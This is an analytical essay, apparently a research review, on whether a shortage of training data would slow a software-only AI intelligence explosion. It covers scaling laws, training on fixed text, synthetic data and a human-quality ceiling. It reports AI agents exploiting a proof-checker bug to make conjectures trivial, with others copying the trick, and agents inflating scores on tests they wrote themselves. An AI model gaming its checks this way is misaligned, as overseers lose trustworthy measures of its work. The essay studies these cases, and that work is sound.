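Under Hoffmann's rule, a company whose training runs stayed at 10²⁷ FLOP would want the same 58 trillion tokens at the end of the loop as at the start. That is about a fifth of the effective stock of public text.

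But some software improvements let the same chips do more training. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes a method in which a model spends the first 20 to 40% of pretraining reading and predicting small groups of neighbouring tokens instead of single ones. In tests on models with up to 10 billion parameters, this made pretraining two to three times as fast without changing the training data or the design of the finished model. A company that kept finding speedups like this could do bigger training runs and would want more text for them. By the square-root rule, a 25-fold speedup would require five times as much text, which is the whole stock.

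A company's demand for text rises if its software progress makes operations more efficient, and falls if that progress lets models learn more from each token.

### Using the same text in every experiment

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set score as fast as possible. Entrants change the code and settings but all use the same text. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* analyses the records from 2024 to 2026 and finds that almost all the algorithmic gains came from cutting the number of operations.

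Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code spent two weeks on one version of the contest. Their goal was to reach the target in fewer training steps, and they could change only the optimiser (the method for adjusting parameters), its schedules, the starting values and some settings. They did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 Nvidia H200 chip-hours. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

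None of those runs needed new text, which supports Davidson's point about experiments, but the gain was only 2% and came from a very small model. One commenter on *How the nanogpt speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compares the contest to finding better ways to grow *E. coli* as a hobby, and doubts it would help a well-funded company.

Repeated experiments do make held-out text, which the model hasn't trained on, less reliable for comparing models. Researchers judge each run on this text, and scores vary a little by chance. If 10,000 variants were all equally good, the best would still look almost four standard deviations better than the average. A company can guard against this by retesting the winners on a very small amount of fresh text.

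### Matching an old model and surpassing it

The definition of software progress is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers measure it by how little compute a developer now needs to match an older model. But a software-only loop has to produce models better than any that exist, and methods that save compute in matching an older model may not do that.

Suppose a new algorithm lets a company match last year's model with a tenth of the computation. Forecasters usually treat the company as if it had ten times as many chips. In his February review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho draws this as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against computation, so that the same computation gives a higher capability. But when a developer had ten times the computation, it also used about three times as much text (√10 ≈ 3.2). The new algorithm is as good as a tenfold larger run only if it also makes up for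 the lack of that extra text.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs makes this clearer:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, A/N^α is the error that comes from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the error that comes from having only D tokens. (These constants are unrelated to the symbols in the growth model.) Suppose that size and data each account for half of the avoidable error. Improvements that make a network behave like a larger one can then remove at most half of that error, however many there are. To remove the rest, developers need more text or algorithms that learn more from the text they have.

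Beren Millidge thinks better data was essential to past gains in capability. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he writes that a model as large as GPT-4 but trained on GPT-3's dataset would be substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, even if that dataset were enlarged to the size of GPT-4's. He adds that probably nobody has trained such a model, so this is probably untested.

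Recent results in mathematics and computer security are evidence against the idea that AI needs human examples at the same level to gain new capabilities. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-written proof about the equations of fluid flow, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in one batch, and nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel that AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for. No one had written down these answers before. However, the models had learned mathematics and programming from human text, and they worked on problems where a computer could check at least part of the result.

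### Whether past algorithms made data go further

If past algorithms mostly helped models learn more from each token, the gap between matching and surpassing would matter much less. The main evidence comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on three standard sets of text, two drawn from Wikipedia. It fits a version of Hoffmann's formula in which "effective" parameters and "effective" data can each grow every year. If effective data doubles in a year, a model trained on a given text collection does as well as one trained on twice as much text would have done the year before.

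Their central estimates imply that effective data doubled about every nine months, while effective model size took about twelve years to double. Nearly all the progress was therefore "data-augmenting", meaning it had the same effect as more data. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues omitted parameter efficiency gains from their main table because these gains were "almost always 0%". Of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, they attributed 50% to more parameters, 26% to more data and 24% to using data more efficiently.

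A doubling every nine months is about 2.5-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold yearly growth of real training sets. If that pace continued, better algorithms alone could replace the growth in text that the data wall would stop.

But Ho and colleagues explain that the split between data and model size is very uncertain. Neither trend is statistically significant by itself. A larger estimate for one comes with a smaller estimate for the other, so only the combined rate is clear. They also tried a version of the formula in which algorithms never make data go further. Its average error on models held out of the fit was 0.0492, against 0.0486 for their preferred version, so it fits the records almost as well.

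They also can't distinguish between models learning more from the same text and the text itself improving. In one earlier experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, including Wikipedia and other high-quality sources in a fixed amount of training text cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.27 to 5.59 on a Wikipedia test. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress cuts perplexity by about 10%, so this change in the text was equivalent to nearly four years of progress. Loss often doesn't reflect the benefits of better data, but it does when the new text resembles the test. Patel's experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also suggests that better text explains much of the progress.

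In computer vision, however, Erdil and Besiroglu found in 2022 that most algorithmic progress saved computation rather than data. For language models, one of the two largest advances that Gundlach and colleagues identified was Hoffmann's rule, under which developers should use more text. The claim that software progress has always reduced the need for data is therefore weak, although the next set of algorithms could reduce it if researchers aim for that.

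### Training on a fixed collection of text

Several groups have started trying to train better models on a fixed amount of data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation.

With the usual methods, the model began to memorise the text instead of learning general patterns when the Stanford team repeated the text too many times or made the model too large. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The team then raised weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small, to about 30 times the usual strength. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew, and extrapolating that trend gives a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

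They did better with an ensemble, training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns. Three models of 300 million parameters each beat the 3.43 that one infinitely large model would reach. With ever more models, the limit was 3.34, or 3.27 after they adjusted the settings. When they combined larger models with larger ensembles, they estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result, even with unlimited computation.

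Using an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every model has to process every question. The team therefore trained one small model to copy the predictions of an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the normal way on all 73 billion.

This is the clearest evidence that better algorithms can reach a new level of performance with the same text. The ordinary method could not have reached that level with any amount of computation. But the level was new only for models trained on 200 million tokens, and models trained on more text had passed it long before.

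The NanoGPT Slowrun reverses the speedrun's rules by fixing the text at 100 million tokens and letting entrants use as much computation as they like. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe their entry, a model of 1.8 billion parameters. During training, they repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. This moves the model from one good solution to another, and they save a copy at each one. Each new copy also learns from the previous copy's predictions. They then combine the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the copies that prove more useful on text none of them has seen.

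Their strongest conventional entry trained eight separate models for 256 passes through the text in total and matched what the contest's starting recipe would have achieved with 10 times as much text. The new method matched that result with about 56 passes. Its performance was equivalent to using the starting recipe with about 12 times as much text after 256 passes, and 12.9 times as much after 960.

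Returns fell quickly, and in the last step almost four times the computation added less than a tenth to the gain. Average accuracy on three practical tests of science and common sense also rose only slightly, from 64.4% for the conventional entry to 66.0% for the best version. The standard error on each test was about one percentage point, so chance could explain much of the difference on any single test.

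Both methods use computation to make up for missing text. In the longest Slowrun entry, the models processed 96 billion tokens to match what the starting recipe would do with about 1.3 billion distinct tokens. That makes sense for a company with more chips than text. In a software-only loop, chips are scarce, and a company would have to divert them from running its experiments and its AI researchers. Nobody could train a leading model on tens of trillions of tokens 960 times over. To help the loop, a method would have to save text without using much more computation. Of these results, only the ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematics looks like a candidate, because the alternative, training on 73 billion tokens, also takes a lot of computation.

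### Tasks, checks and measures of success

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves programs without a dataset of good ones. It keeps a population of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, AlphaEvolve has improved data-centre scheduling, circuit designs and the code that chips use to multiply matrices, an operation that makes up much of the computation in training. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%.

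People still have to tell a software-only loop what counts as better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes mathematicians' use of AlphaEvolve and notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. The user also writes a description of the problem and a simple program to start from. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out constraints they hadn't thought to state, and scoring rules that led to valid solutions instead of useless ones. This input might fill a few pages, so it hardly counts as data in the sense of the data wall, but producing it took expert work that a loop without people would have to replace.

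AI research has an advantage here because many of its results are easy to check automatically. Chan and colleagues also estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of these researchers. Some could spend all their time writing tasks and tests.

The difficulty is knowing whether the tests are any good. Models soon score near the top of any benchmark, so a loop that made AI far better would need a constant supply of harder ones. If AI wrote a flawed test, the next model would learn to exploit the flaw, and its score would rise even if it were no better. People already have trouble writing good tests. For example, OpenAI's developers flagged problems in two thirds of SWE-bench tasks.

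A company's own work can provide some of the tests. OpenAI has a set of debugging problems from its research, and according to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Once AI systems do the debugging, each bug they fix gives the company another problem with a known solution, so the supply of tests grows with the amount of research the AI does. That supply would still contain few bugs that neither people nor AI had managed to find.

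### Models that set their own tasks

In Absolute Zero, a training method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in May 2025, one language model both sets problems and solves them, so people don't write any of the tasks. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. It gets a higher reward for setting problems that it can solve only some of the time, which discourages trivial or impossible ones.

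Zhao and colleagues began with a single example, a program that returns its input. After training, their model did better overall on programming and maths tests than similar models trained at the same stage on tens of thousands of human-curated examples.

However, Zhao and colleagues started with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, which the Chinese company Alibaba had pretrained on trillions of tokens, largely human writing and code. These models had already learned programming and a good deal of mathematics, whereas a network with random parameters would almost never have written a program that ran. AlphaZero could learn Go without human games because the rules fully define the game, but no similar set of rules specifies what AI research requires.

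A software-only loop is limited less by its need for a human-trained starting model than by the types of problem it can generate. Any company that starts a loop will already have a very capable model, and nobody proposes discarding it. Absolute Zero can produce any number of short programs with one correct answer each, which solves a shortage of training data for that skill. It produces nothing like the choice between two research directions, so it does little to broaden the range of skills the training data covers.

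The experiment also covers only one round of improvement, and a loop needs many. A developer could have a trained model write the tasks and much of the text for its successor, repeat this several times with no new human data, and measure whether each generation gained as much as the one before. If the gains shrank quickly, the first round had probably drawn out abilities the model had already learned from human text.

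### How far models are from human sample efficiency

Davidson thinks that by the end of an intelligence explosion, AI will probably need no more data than people do to learn a new skill. Today the gap is large. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or 270 million tokens. The largest published training sets, at 10 to 15 trillion tokens, are 35,000 to 55,000 times as big.

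The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because people also learn by seeing and handling things, they inherit a brain that evolution shaped, and no person knows as much as a large model about law, chemistry and 50 programming languages. The fixed-text experiments allow a closer comparison, since 100 million tokens are about seven years of words at that rate and 200 million are about 15 years. The best Slowrun entry answered 49% of a set of school science questions correctly. Guessing would get about a quarter right, and most teenagers would do much better than the model.

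Davidson describes four ways to close the gap: better training algorithms, learning from context, synthetic data, and an entirely new approach.

He is least sure about better training algorithms, since it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved so far. People can learn from that little data, so some algorithm can. In reinforcement learning, a 2021 study by Florian Dorner found that the amount of practice needed to reach a given score in Atari games and simulated physics tasks had halved every 5 to 18 months. For language models, the best available figure is nine months, from Ho and colleagues, but it is uncertain. Closing a gap of 35,000 to 55,000 times takes 15 or 16 doublings, or about 12 years at that pace. If AI made the research ten times as fast, it would take a little over a year. Both numbers rest on the optimistic assumption that the last doublings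 are no harder than the first.

The second way is for a model to learn from material in its context, the text it can see while working on a task, without any change to its parameters. A model given a manual for a programming language it has never seen can often write simple programs in that language straight away. Davidson considers this already much more sample-efficient than training, though with big weaknesses. He expects it to work well only if models can keep notes in their own internal code instead of in words, so that they can build up new concepts. Longer contexts have already helped. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that longer contexts may lower loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress does. But predicting a long document better is not the same as learning a profession, and there is little direct evidence yet that a model can master something large and unfamiliar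 from its context.

Synthetic data has the strongest results. Sample efficiency depends on how much real data a learner needs, so a model that can turn a little experience into a lot of practice is sample-efficient even if it processes a huge amount of text. One of Davidson's examples is EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned to predict what would happen in Atari games and practised largely on its own predictions. After about two hours of real play per game, it scored higher than a typical human tester. Yu and Xiong did something similar for language by rewriting existing text.

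Mandal and colleagues found a related effect in the Slowrun. Each saved copy of their model learned from the previous copy's predictions, and the copies improved, even though theory suggests that models trained repeatedly on their own output should get worse. A prediction holds more information than the text because it also shows which other words could reasonably have come next. The copies still had the original text to keep them on track, which a loop running entirely on synthetic data would lack.

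The last way is to find a new approach. An AI company in the middle of an intelligence explosion could search for one with a very large number of AI researchers, and Davidson counts on this if deep learning turns out to have a limit on sample efficiency. Nobody has found such an approach yet, so there is no evidence that this will work. Testing one would at least take little compute. Many algorithms show their value only in huge training runs, but a method that learned from 100 million tokens as well as a child does would stand out in a small experiment on text that anyone can download.

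## What happens when AI passes the best human-made data

A software-only loop can start with everything people have published about AI, but Tom Davidson expects its AI systems to outgrow that material by becoming better than the experts they learned from and by inventing methods that no person has written about. In his Forethought essay, he argues that both developments will slow the loop but not stop it from accelerating.

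### Training AI beyond the best experts

Davidson uses "human-quality ceiling" to mean the quality of the best data that a company can get fairly directly from human experts or from things people have built. A good student's solution is below the ceiling, and a demonstration by a future superintelligence would be far above it. Past improvements moved training data towards the ceiling by collecting skill that already existed. Companies filtered out the worst web pages, and they added examples close to the ceiling by paying former bankers to build financial models.

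Software tasks are harder to set and score when there is no human-made example to copy. A developer can take an existing database program, hide its code and ask a model to rebuild it. The developer knows the task is possible and can score the result easily, since the two programs should give the same answers. A developer who wants a better database than any that exists has no original to compare with, so someone has to decide what "better" means and write tests for it without knowing whether any program could pass them.

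AI can also make better demonstrations by thinking for longer. A model might spend hours on a problem, trying several approaches and checking each one. The next model trains on the best result until it can produce something similar quickly, then spends its own hours on harder problems. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification, and AlphaZero learned Go in a similar way. The long reasoning uses computing time that a human expert's answer would not, and in a loop with a fixed stock of chips, that leaves less for experiments.

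People can already create some data that is better than what experts could produce alone. An expert can write a problem that he can't solve but whose answer he can check, and a model can then supply the solution. Davidson therefore expects data quality to keep improving beyond the best human-made data, but with more effort.

### Inventing methods that nobody has written about

Today's models learned about the transformer mainly from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways, rather than from the paper that introduced it. If a company's AI systems invented a replacement tomorrow, the only writing about it would be a few reports by those systems. The systems might do worse research with the new design than with the old one, even if the new design were better. Davidson calls this setback the paradigm tax. He compares it to general relativity,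 which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917.

The need to learn new inventions from many examples would slow AI-driven AI research most at the start, while AI still needs many more examples than people do. During that period, AI systems could match human researchers at using older techniques but fall behind them at using techniques the AI had just invented. New programming languages would cause the same problem, and new ways of organising research would make old reinforcement learning environments less useful. A company could ignore inventions that were too expensive to train its AI to use, but it would lose the improvements they offered.

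AI could write the missing tutorials, but good examples have to come from using the technique in many settings and finding out what breaks. If 100,000 AI researchers each wrote ten worked examples a day, they would produce a million in one day, but they would repeat the same mistakes throughout if they only half understood the technique. Davidson thinks AI could learn the technique well enough to write good examples, but this would take a lot of work that AI research doesn't require today.

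An experiment with small models gives some idea of how AI absorbs something new. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) made up facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten rewordings of each. (This is Tim Davidson of EPFL, a Swiss university, not Tom Davidson.) The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. That would help a self-training loop, because a model that can recognise good use of a technique can pick out its own best attempts and train on them.

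The researchers then changed the answers. When asked, the models gave the new answer, but they still accepted the old one as correct. An AI researcher might learn a new method and still approve work that relies on the old one. But single facts are much simpler than research methods, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the tax would be.

### Why the slowdown might happen only once

In predicting a single slowdown, Davidson assumes that the lack of human experts makes every improvement above the ceiling harder by about the same amount, so later improvements can still be quicker than earlier ones. He says much the same about the paradigm tax, since every new technique starts without a human literature. The tax could even disappear, because companies deal with it by developing learning methods that need fewer examples, and once those methods are good enough, the next technique takes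 little extra effort to master.

Progress can still accelerate if the handicap grows slightly with each doubling. In the worked series, where each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, a handicap that grew by 10% per doubling would raise the ratio to 0.88, and progress would still accelerate. Growth of 25% per doubling would end the acceleration, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the returns to research are lower, less growth in the handicap would end it. With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so the threshold is about 12%.

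Davidson also considers the possibility that the slowdown is already part of the trend. Data quality may get harder to improve as it nears the ceiling. If so, each improvement already takes companies a little more effort, and the measured pace of software progress reflects this. Once they passed the ceiling, this source of rising difficulty would disappear, and progress would accelerate more than forecasters expect.

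In the worked series, each doubling needs 1.6 times as much research as the last. If the approaching ceiling accounted for a factor of 1.1 of that increase, each doubling past the ceiling would need about 1.45 times as much research as the last (1.6 ÷ 1.1). Each would take 0.73 times as long as the one before, and r would rise from about 1.5 to about 1.85. This assumes that the difficulty stops growing at the ceiling, but it might keep growing as AI moves further above it.

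Davidson thinks a sudden slowdown at the ceiling is more likely, because collecting existing skill and creating new skill are different kinds of work. He expects the slowdown to be fairly small. Data in many areas has been close to the ceiling for some time, and he finds it plausible that software progress there hasn't slowed. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up fits this, although heavier spending on data and more help from AI could have hidden a slowdown. He estimates that the explosion would take at most about twice as long, but this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

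### Whether checking stays easier than finding

Davidson's optimism about the ceiling depends on hard problems being easier to set and check than to solve. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* generalizes this idea, proposing that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the result. If checking keeps its advantage over solving as tasks get harder, the handicap should stay roughly constant.

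Mathematical proof is the best case for improving past human-made data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, ranks the signals AI can learn from by reliability. Proof checkers rank highest because they accept only valid proofs, so a system can practise indefinitely without learning from a false result. Trained models used as judges rank lower. The survey finds that the strongest self-improvement has come from the most reliable signals, though it presents this as a qualitative pattern. In one study it describes, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of change per round fell by 55%, and by the end the models were mostly rewording what they had. When they received a single outside check in the third round, the amount of change rose again.

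AI agents also have more reason to look for flaws in the software that checks their work when tasks become too hard to solve honestly. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. When the agents began to struggle, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a conjecture as something trivial. Others copied the trick, while some objected and organised a boycott. Even the most reliable kind of check can therefore fail if its software has a flaw. Genewein and colleagues regard measuring general ability beyond the human level as an unsolved problem that could slow AI progress.

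Outside mathematics, someone has to write the checks that grade an AI's work. *Veritas* (2026), which studies how to generate these checks with AI, gives the example of a customer asking for a refund. The company's policy also requires the agent to confirm the refund beforehand and report it afterwards, but the task doesn't mention this. Even experts miss things like this. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench, developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions.

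The AI-written checks in *Veritas* also err mainly by rejecting correct solutions. While AI is learning what people already know, this is the safer mistake, because it wastes attempts but doesn't teach anything false. It could be more harmful once AI passes the best human-made data, because a test designed around familiar methods is most likely to reject unusual answers, including any that are better than an expert's.

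*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) finds that agents that write their own tests can raise their scores on those tests without getting better at the real task. The usual rules that agents write for themselves don't reliably prevent this. The paper attributes the problem more to the loss of any outside standard than to AI having written the tests.

Much of AI research can still be checked against outside standards, such as how fast a program runs or how well a model does on a test its developer didn't write. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had automated researchers propose training methods and training data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. Public benchmarks could measure all ten, and the best methods reduced them significantly.

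AI does much worse where no such measurement exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while *TASTE* estimated that another researcher would agree on 77%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

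The experts didn't agree much with each other either. Before they discussed the proposals, their agreement was 53%, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by having them talk, then keeping only the pairs where they felt confident and had given clearly different scores. For many proposals, then, even a very good checker has no agreed answer to check against.

If AI systems made the measurable improvements first, a growing share of the remaining work would be hard to check, and the lack of human judgement would hinder each step of the loop more. That share might stay the same if better AI also found ways to measure things that had been matters of opinion.

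One experiment tests the equal-handicap premise almost directly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. They measured the chip time each model needed to match the best human expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

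On four of the problems, they also hid the scoring method and the validation data from two older models, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell to 49% of its normal value and Claude Opus 4.5's to 40%. Opus 5.0 was about eight times as efficient as Opus 4.5 to begin with, yet it lost about the same proportion of its efficiency, as we would expect if Davidson's argument is right. But with only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant, and the intervals run from a loss of more than 80% to no loss. The problems were also well within what human experts could do.

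### How far synthetic data can get from human data

The handicap would also grow if AI-made data became less useful the further it got from anything people had written. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving or get worse. Davidson accepts that training only on AI-made data often works less well than training on a mixture that keeps some human data. In a loop, the mixture could still include human data, but that data would increasingly describe obsolete methods.

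Genewein and colleagues consider how far models can go beyond the ideas they inherit. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think such a model is very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would have no concept of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. If each major advance in AI needs concepts further from human writing than the last, the paradigm tax would rise each time. But AI research is a more favourable case than physics, because a system can test new training ideas on the chips it already has.

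*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some evidence that AI's ideas get worse as they move away from what people are doing. It collected more than 90,000 research proposals from six models, which had seen only a 2025 snapshot of the literature, and compared them with papers published in 2026. Experts reviewed a selection without knowing which were AI-written. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. However, the experts were rating how likely the proposals were to succeed, and nobody had carried them out. Reviewers may also underrate unfamiliar ideas.

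The paradigm tax has barely had a chance to appear. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model examine 540 final submissions by AI systems in their experiment, along with about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The model found no component that was missing from the published literature. The better submissions mostly combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything new on these problems either, so the result doesn't show that AI is less original than they are. But AI's gains in this kind of research have so far come from techniques that people have already written about, so they can't show how much AI would struggle with techniques of its own.

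### Whether a loop needs human-like sample efficiency first

Davidson assumes that the loop can begin while AI still needs far more examples than people do to learn. A commenter on the newsletter version of the Forethought essay doubts this, arguing that research taste has to keep up with a constantly changing field, and a slow-learning AI's taste would be out of date by the time it had seen enough examples. Accelerating progress without more chips might therefore be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people. This is close to Tom Reed's view, in Transformer, that AI needs data to master research in the first place.

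If they are right, the data shortage affects timelines again. The loop would have to wait for a better learning method, perhaps for years, but would then start without much of a paradigm tax. Davidson agrees that once AI learns as efficiently as people, the next model could learn a new technique from a write-up alone.

The reader allows that AI's other strengths might bring parity well before that, and Davidson expects this. He thinks that in practice people would keep doing the parts of research with the least data, where they have the biggest advantage. A company without human researchers could still get by through constant checking and very long reasoning. This would slow it down a lot, but AI could make up for it elsewhere.

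Davidson also passes on a point from Carl Shulman, who commented on the essay. Human researchers have to learn new techniques too, and nobody has ten years of experience with a technique invented last month. Thousands of AI copies can read everything about it and practise it at the same time, and what each copy learns can be combined in a single model.

As a rough calculation, suppose a person needs 2,000 hours, about a working year, to develop good judgement about a new technique, and AI needs a thousand times as much practice. Ten thousand copies working at human speed would finish the 2 million hours in 200 hours, or just over eight days. Poor sample efficiency would then mainly increase the number of chips needed, rather than the time.

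The practice may also take chips, because a researcher learns taste by running experiments. Each run in *TasteVal* could use one chip for up to 40 hours, so a company with 100,000 chips to spare could do 100,000 such runs in less than two days. But it completes only a handful of its largest training runs each year, so the reader's objection is strongest for decisions about runs of that size.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* raises another doubt, that copies of one model draw on the same range of ideas, so each added copy contributes less. It also cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up work that only partly divides among them. If a tenth of the practice has to happen in sequence, for example because each round depends on what was learned in the last, no number of copies can make it more than ten times as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise note that a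 longer run gives more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster only gives more experiments per round.

Some evidence suggests that AI is closer to human efficiency than the reader assumes, at least in small and unfamiliar worlds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers a set of games without instructions, in which players must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. Astra needed software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves to achieve this result. Its best score with only its own written notes was 62.7%, compared with 99.9% with the software.

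These games have fixed rules and clear goals, and people typically finish one in about ten minutes. Research taste takes years to develop, and the rules of research change in the meantime. The human players were also ordinary members of the public.

Models' taste on fixed problems has improved quickly without human-like sample efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency in using experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Neither trend shows whether models can choose problems well or work with methods missing from their training data, because the experiments didn't test those abilities.

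### Telling a constant handicap from a growing one

One slow doubling wouldn't show whether the handicap was fixed or growing, because either kind would cause it. Suppose the worked series reaches the ceiling after three doublings, and a fixed handicap of 1.5 applies from then on. The first six doublings would take 4, 3.2, 2.6, 3.1, 2.5 and 2.0 months, so progress would slow once and then speed up again. If the handicap instead grew by 30% with each doubling after the fourth, the last three would take 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 months. An observer couldn't tell the two cases apart until the fifth doubling was over.

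Researchers could look for the difference earlier with an experiment on the paradigm tax. They would train a model on text from before a certain technique appeared, then give it only the original paper and whatever practice material it could make for itself. They would record how much computation it needed to use the technique as well as it used older ones. They would then repeat this with a second technique that builds on the first, again without any other human writing about either. If both techniques took similar amounts of computation, that would suggest a constant handicap. If the second took clearly more, that would suggest a growing one.

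*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes related tests, including experiments that separate the effect of data on software gains from the effect of algorithms. AI companies could also use their own records to track how much chip time they spend making and checking new training data for each equal gain in capability. If the handicap were constant, this work would take up about the same share of the chip time for each gain, so a share that kept rising from one model to the next would be an early sign that the handicap was growing.

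## Whether gains in AI research carry over to the rest of the economy

Takeoff speed can mean how fast AI improves at AI research, or how fast it becomes better than people at most work. A software-only loop directly increases only the first. If a company trains AI mostly on research and related skills such as programming and maths, that AI could become better than any person at designing neural networks but still be unable to run a hotel or plan a factory's maintenance.

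Many forecasters expect a short gap between the automation of coding and AI that outdoes the best people at every intellectual task. *AI 2027* puts the gap at about a year in its scenario, according to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026). A shortage of data could make it much longer, because AI companies have detailed records of their own research but very few records of other people's jobs.

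### When only research skills accelerate

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capability (C₁), which is skill at improving AI algorithms, from broad capability (C₂), which is skill at economically valuable work in general. Better algorithms raise both, but only C₁ speeds up the search for further improvements, so the feedback loop in AI research can accelerate regardless of how C₂ changes.

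Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much of each improvement in algorithms reaches it, which Cunningham and colleagues call the passthrough. If a 1% improvement in algorithms always adds the same percentage to C₂, broad capability speeds up whenever algorithms do. If the passthrough shrinks as algorithms improve, broad capability may slow down while research is still speeding up. The condition for broad acceleration is therefore the condition for the research loop with one extra term, the rate at which the passthrough changes:

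ε(dA/dt, A) + ε(dA/dt, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A) / d log A > 1

A is algorithmic efficiency, and ε(X, Y) is the percentage change in X from a 1% increase in Y. The first term is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, and the second is the feedback loop through narrow capability. If the first two terms sum to more than 1, research accelerates. The third term is the elasticity of the passthrough, or "superelasticity", which is negative if a lack of data makes broad capability respond less and less to better algorithms.

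The condition follows because the growth rate of C₂ equals the growth rate of A multiplied by the passthrough. The first two terms, minus 1, give the percentage by which the growth rate of A rises for each 1% increase in A. Adding the third term gives the corresponding percentage for the growth rate of C₂.

In the worked example, each doubling of software takes 0.8 times as long as the last, so the growth rate rises by 25% per doubling. The first two terms add up to about 1.32. Broad capability keeps accelerating as long as the third term stays above −0.32, so the passthrough can shrink by up to a fifth with each doubling.

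A fixed stock of data on ordinary work would eventually break that limit. Suppose broad capability is C₂ = 1/(1/A + 1/D), where A is the level of software and D is the stock of data, and A starts at a tenth of D. After seven doublings of A, which take just under 16 months, software is 128 times better and broad capability is about ten times better. The next seven doublings take about three months and improve software another 128-fold, but they raise broad capability by only 8%.

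Cunningham and colleagues find this kind of split plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, though they call the clean division a strong simplification. The skills that accelerate would probably include much of mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. Progress there would have real economic effects and might spill over into work that is harder to check. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. This would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't expect the models themselves to become "dramatically different in nature".

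### Reed's case that benchmarks drift from real ability

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Tom Reed applies it to a company whose AI systems improve themselves inside a data centre. The company would choose each new model by its benchmark scores. Those scores would keep rising, but beyond some point the gains would no longer carry over to work outside the data centre.

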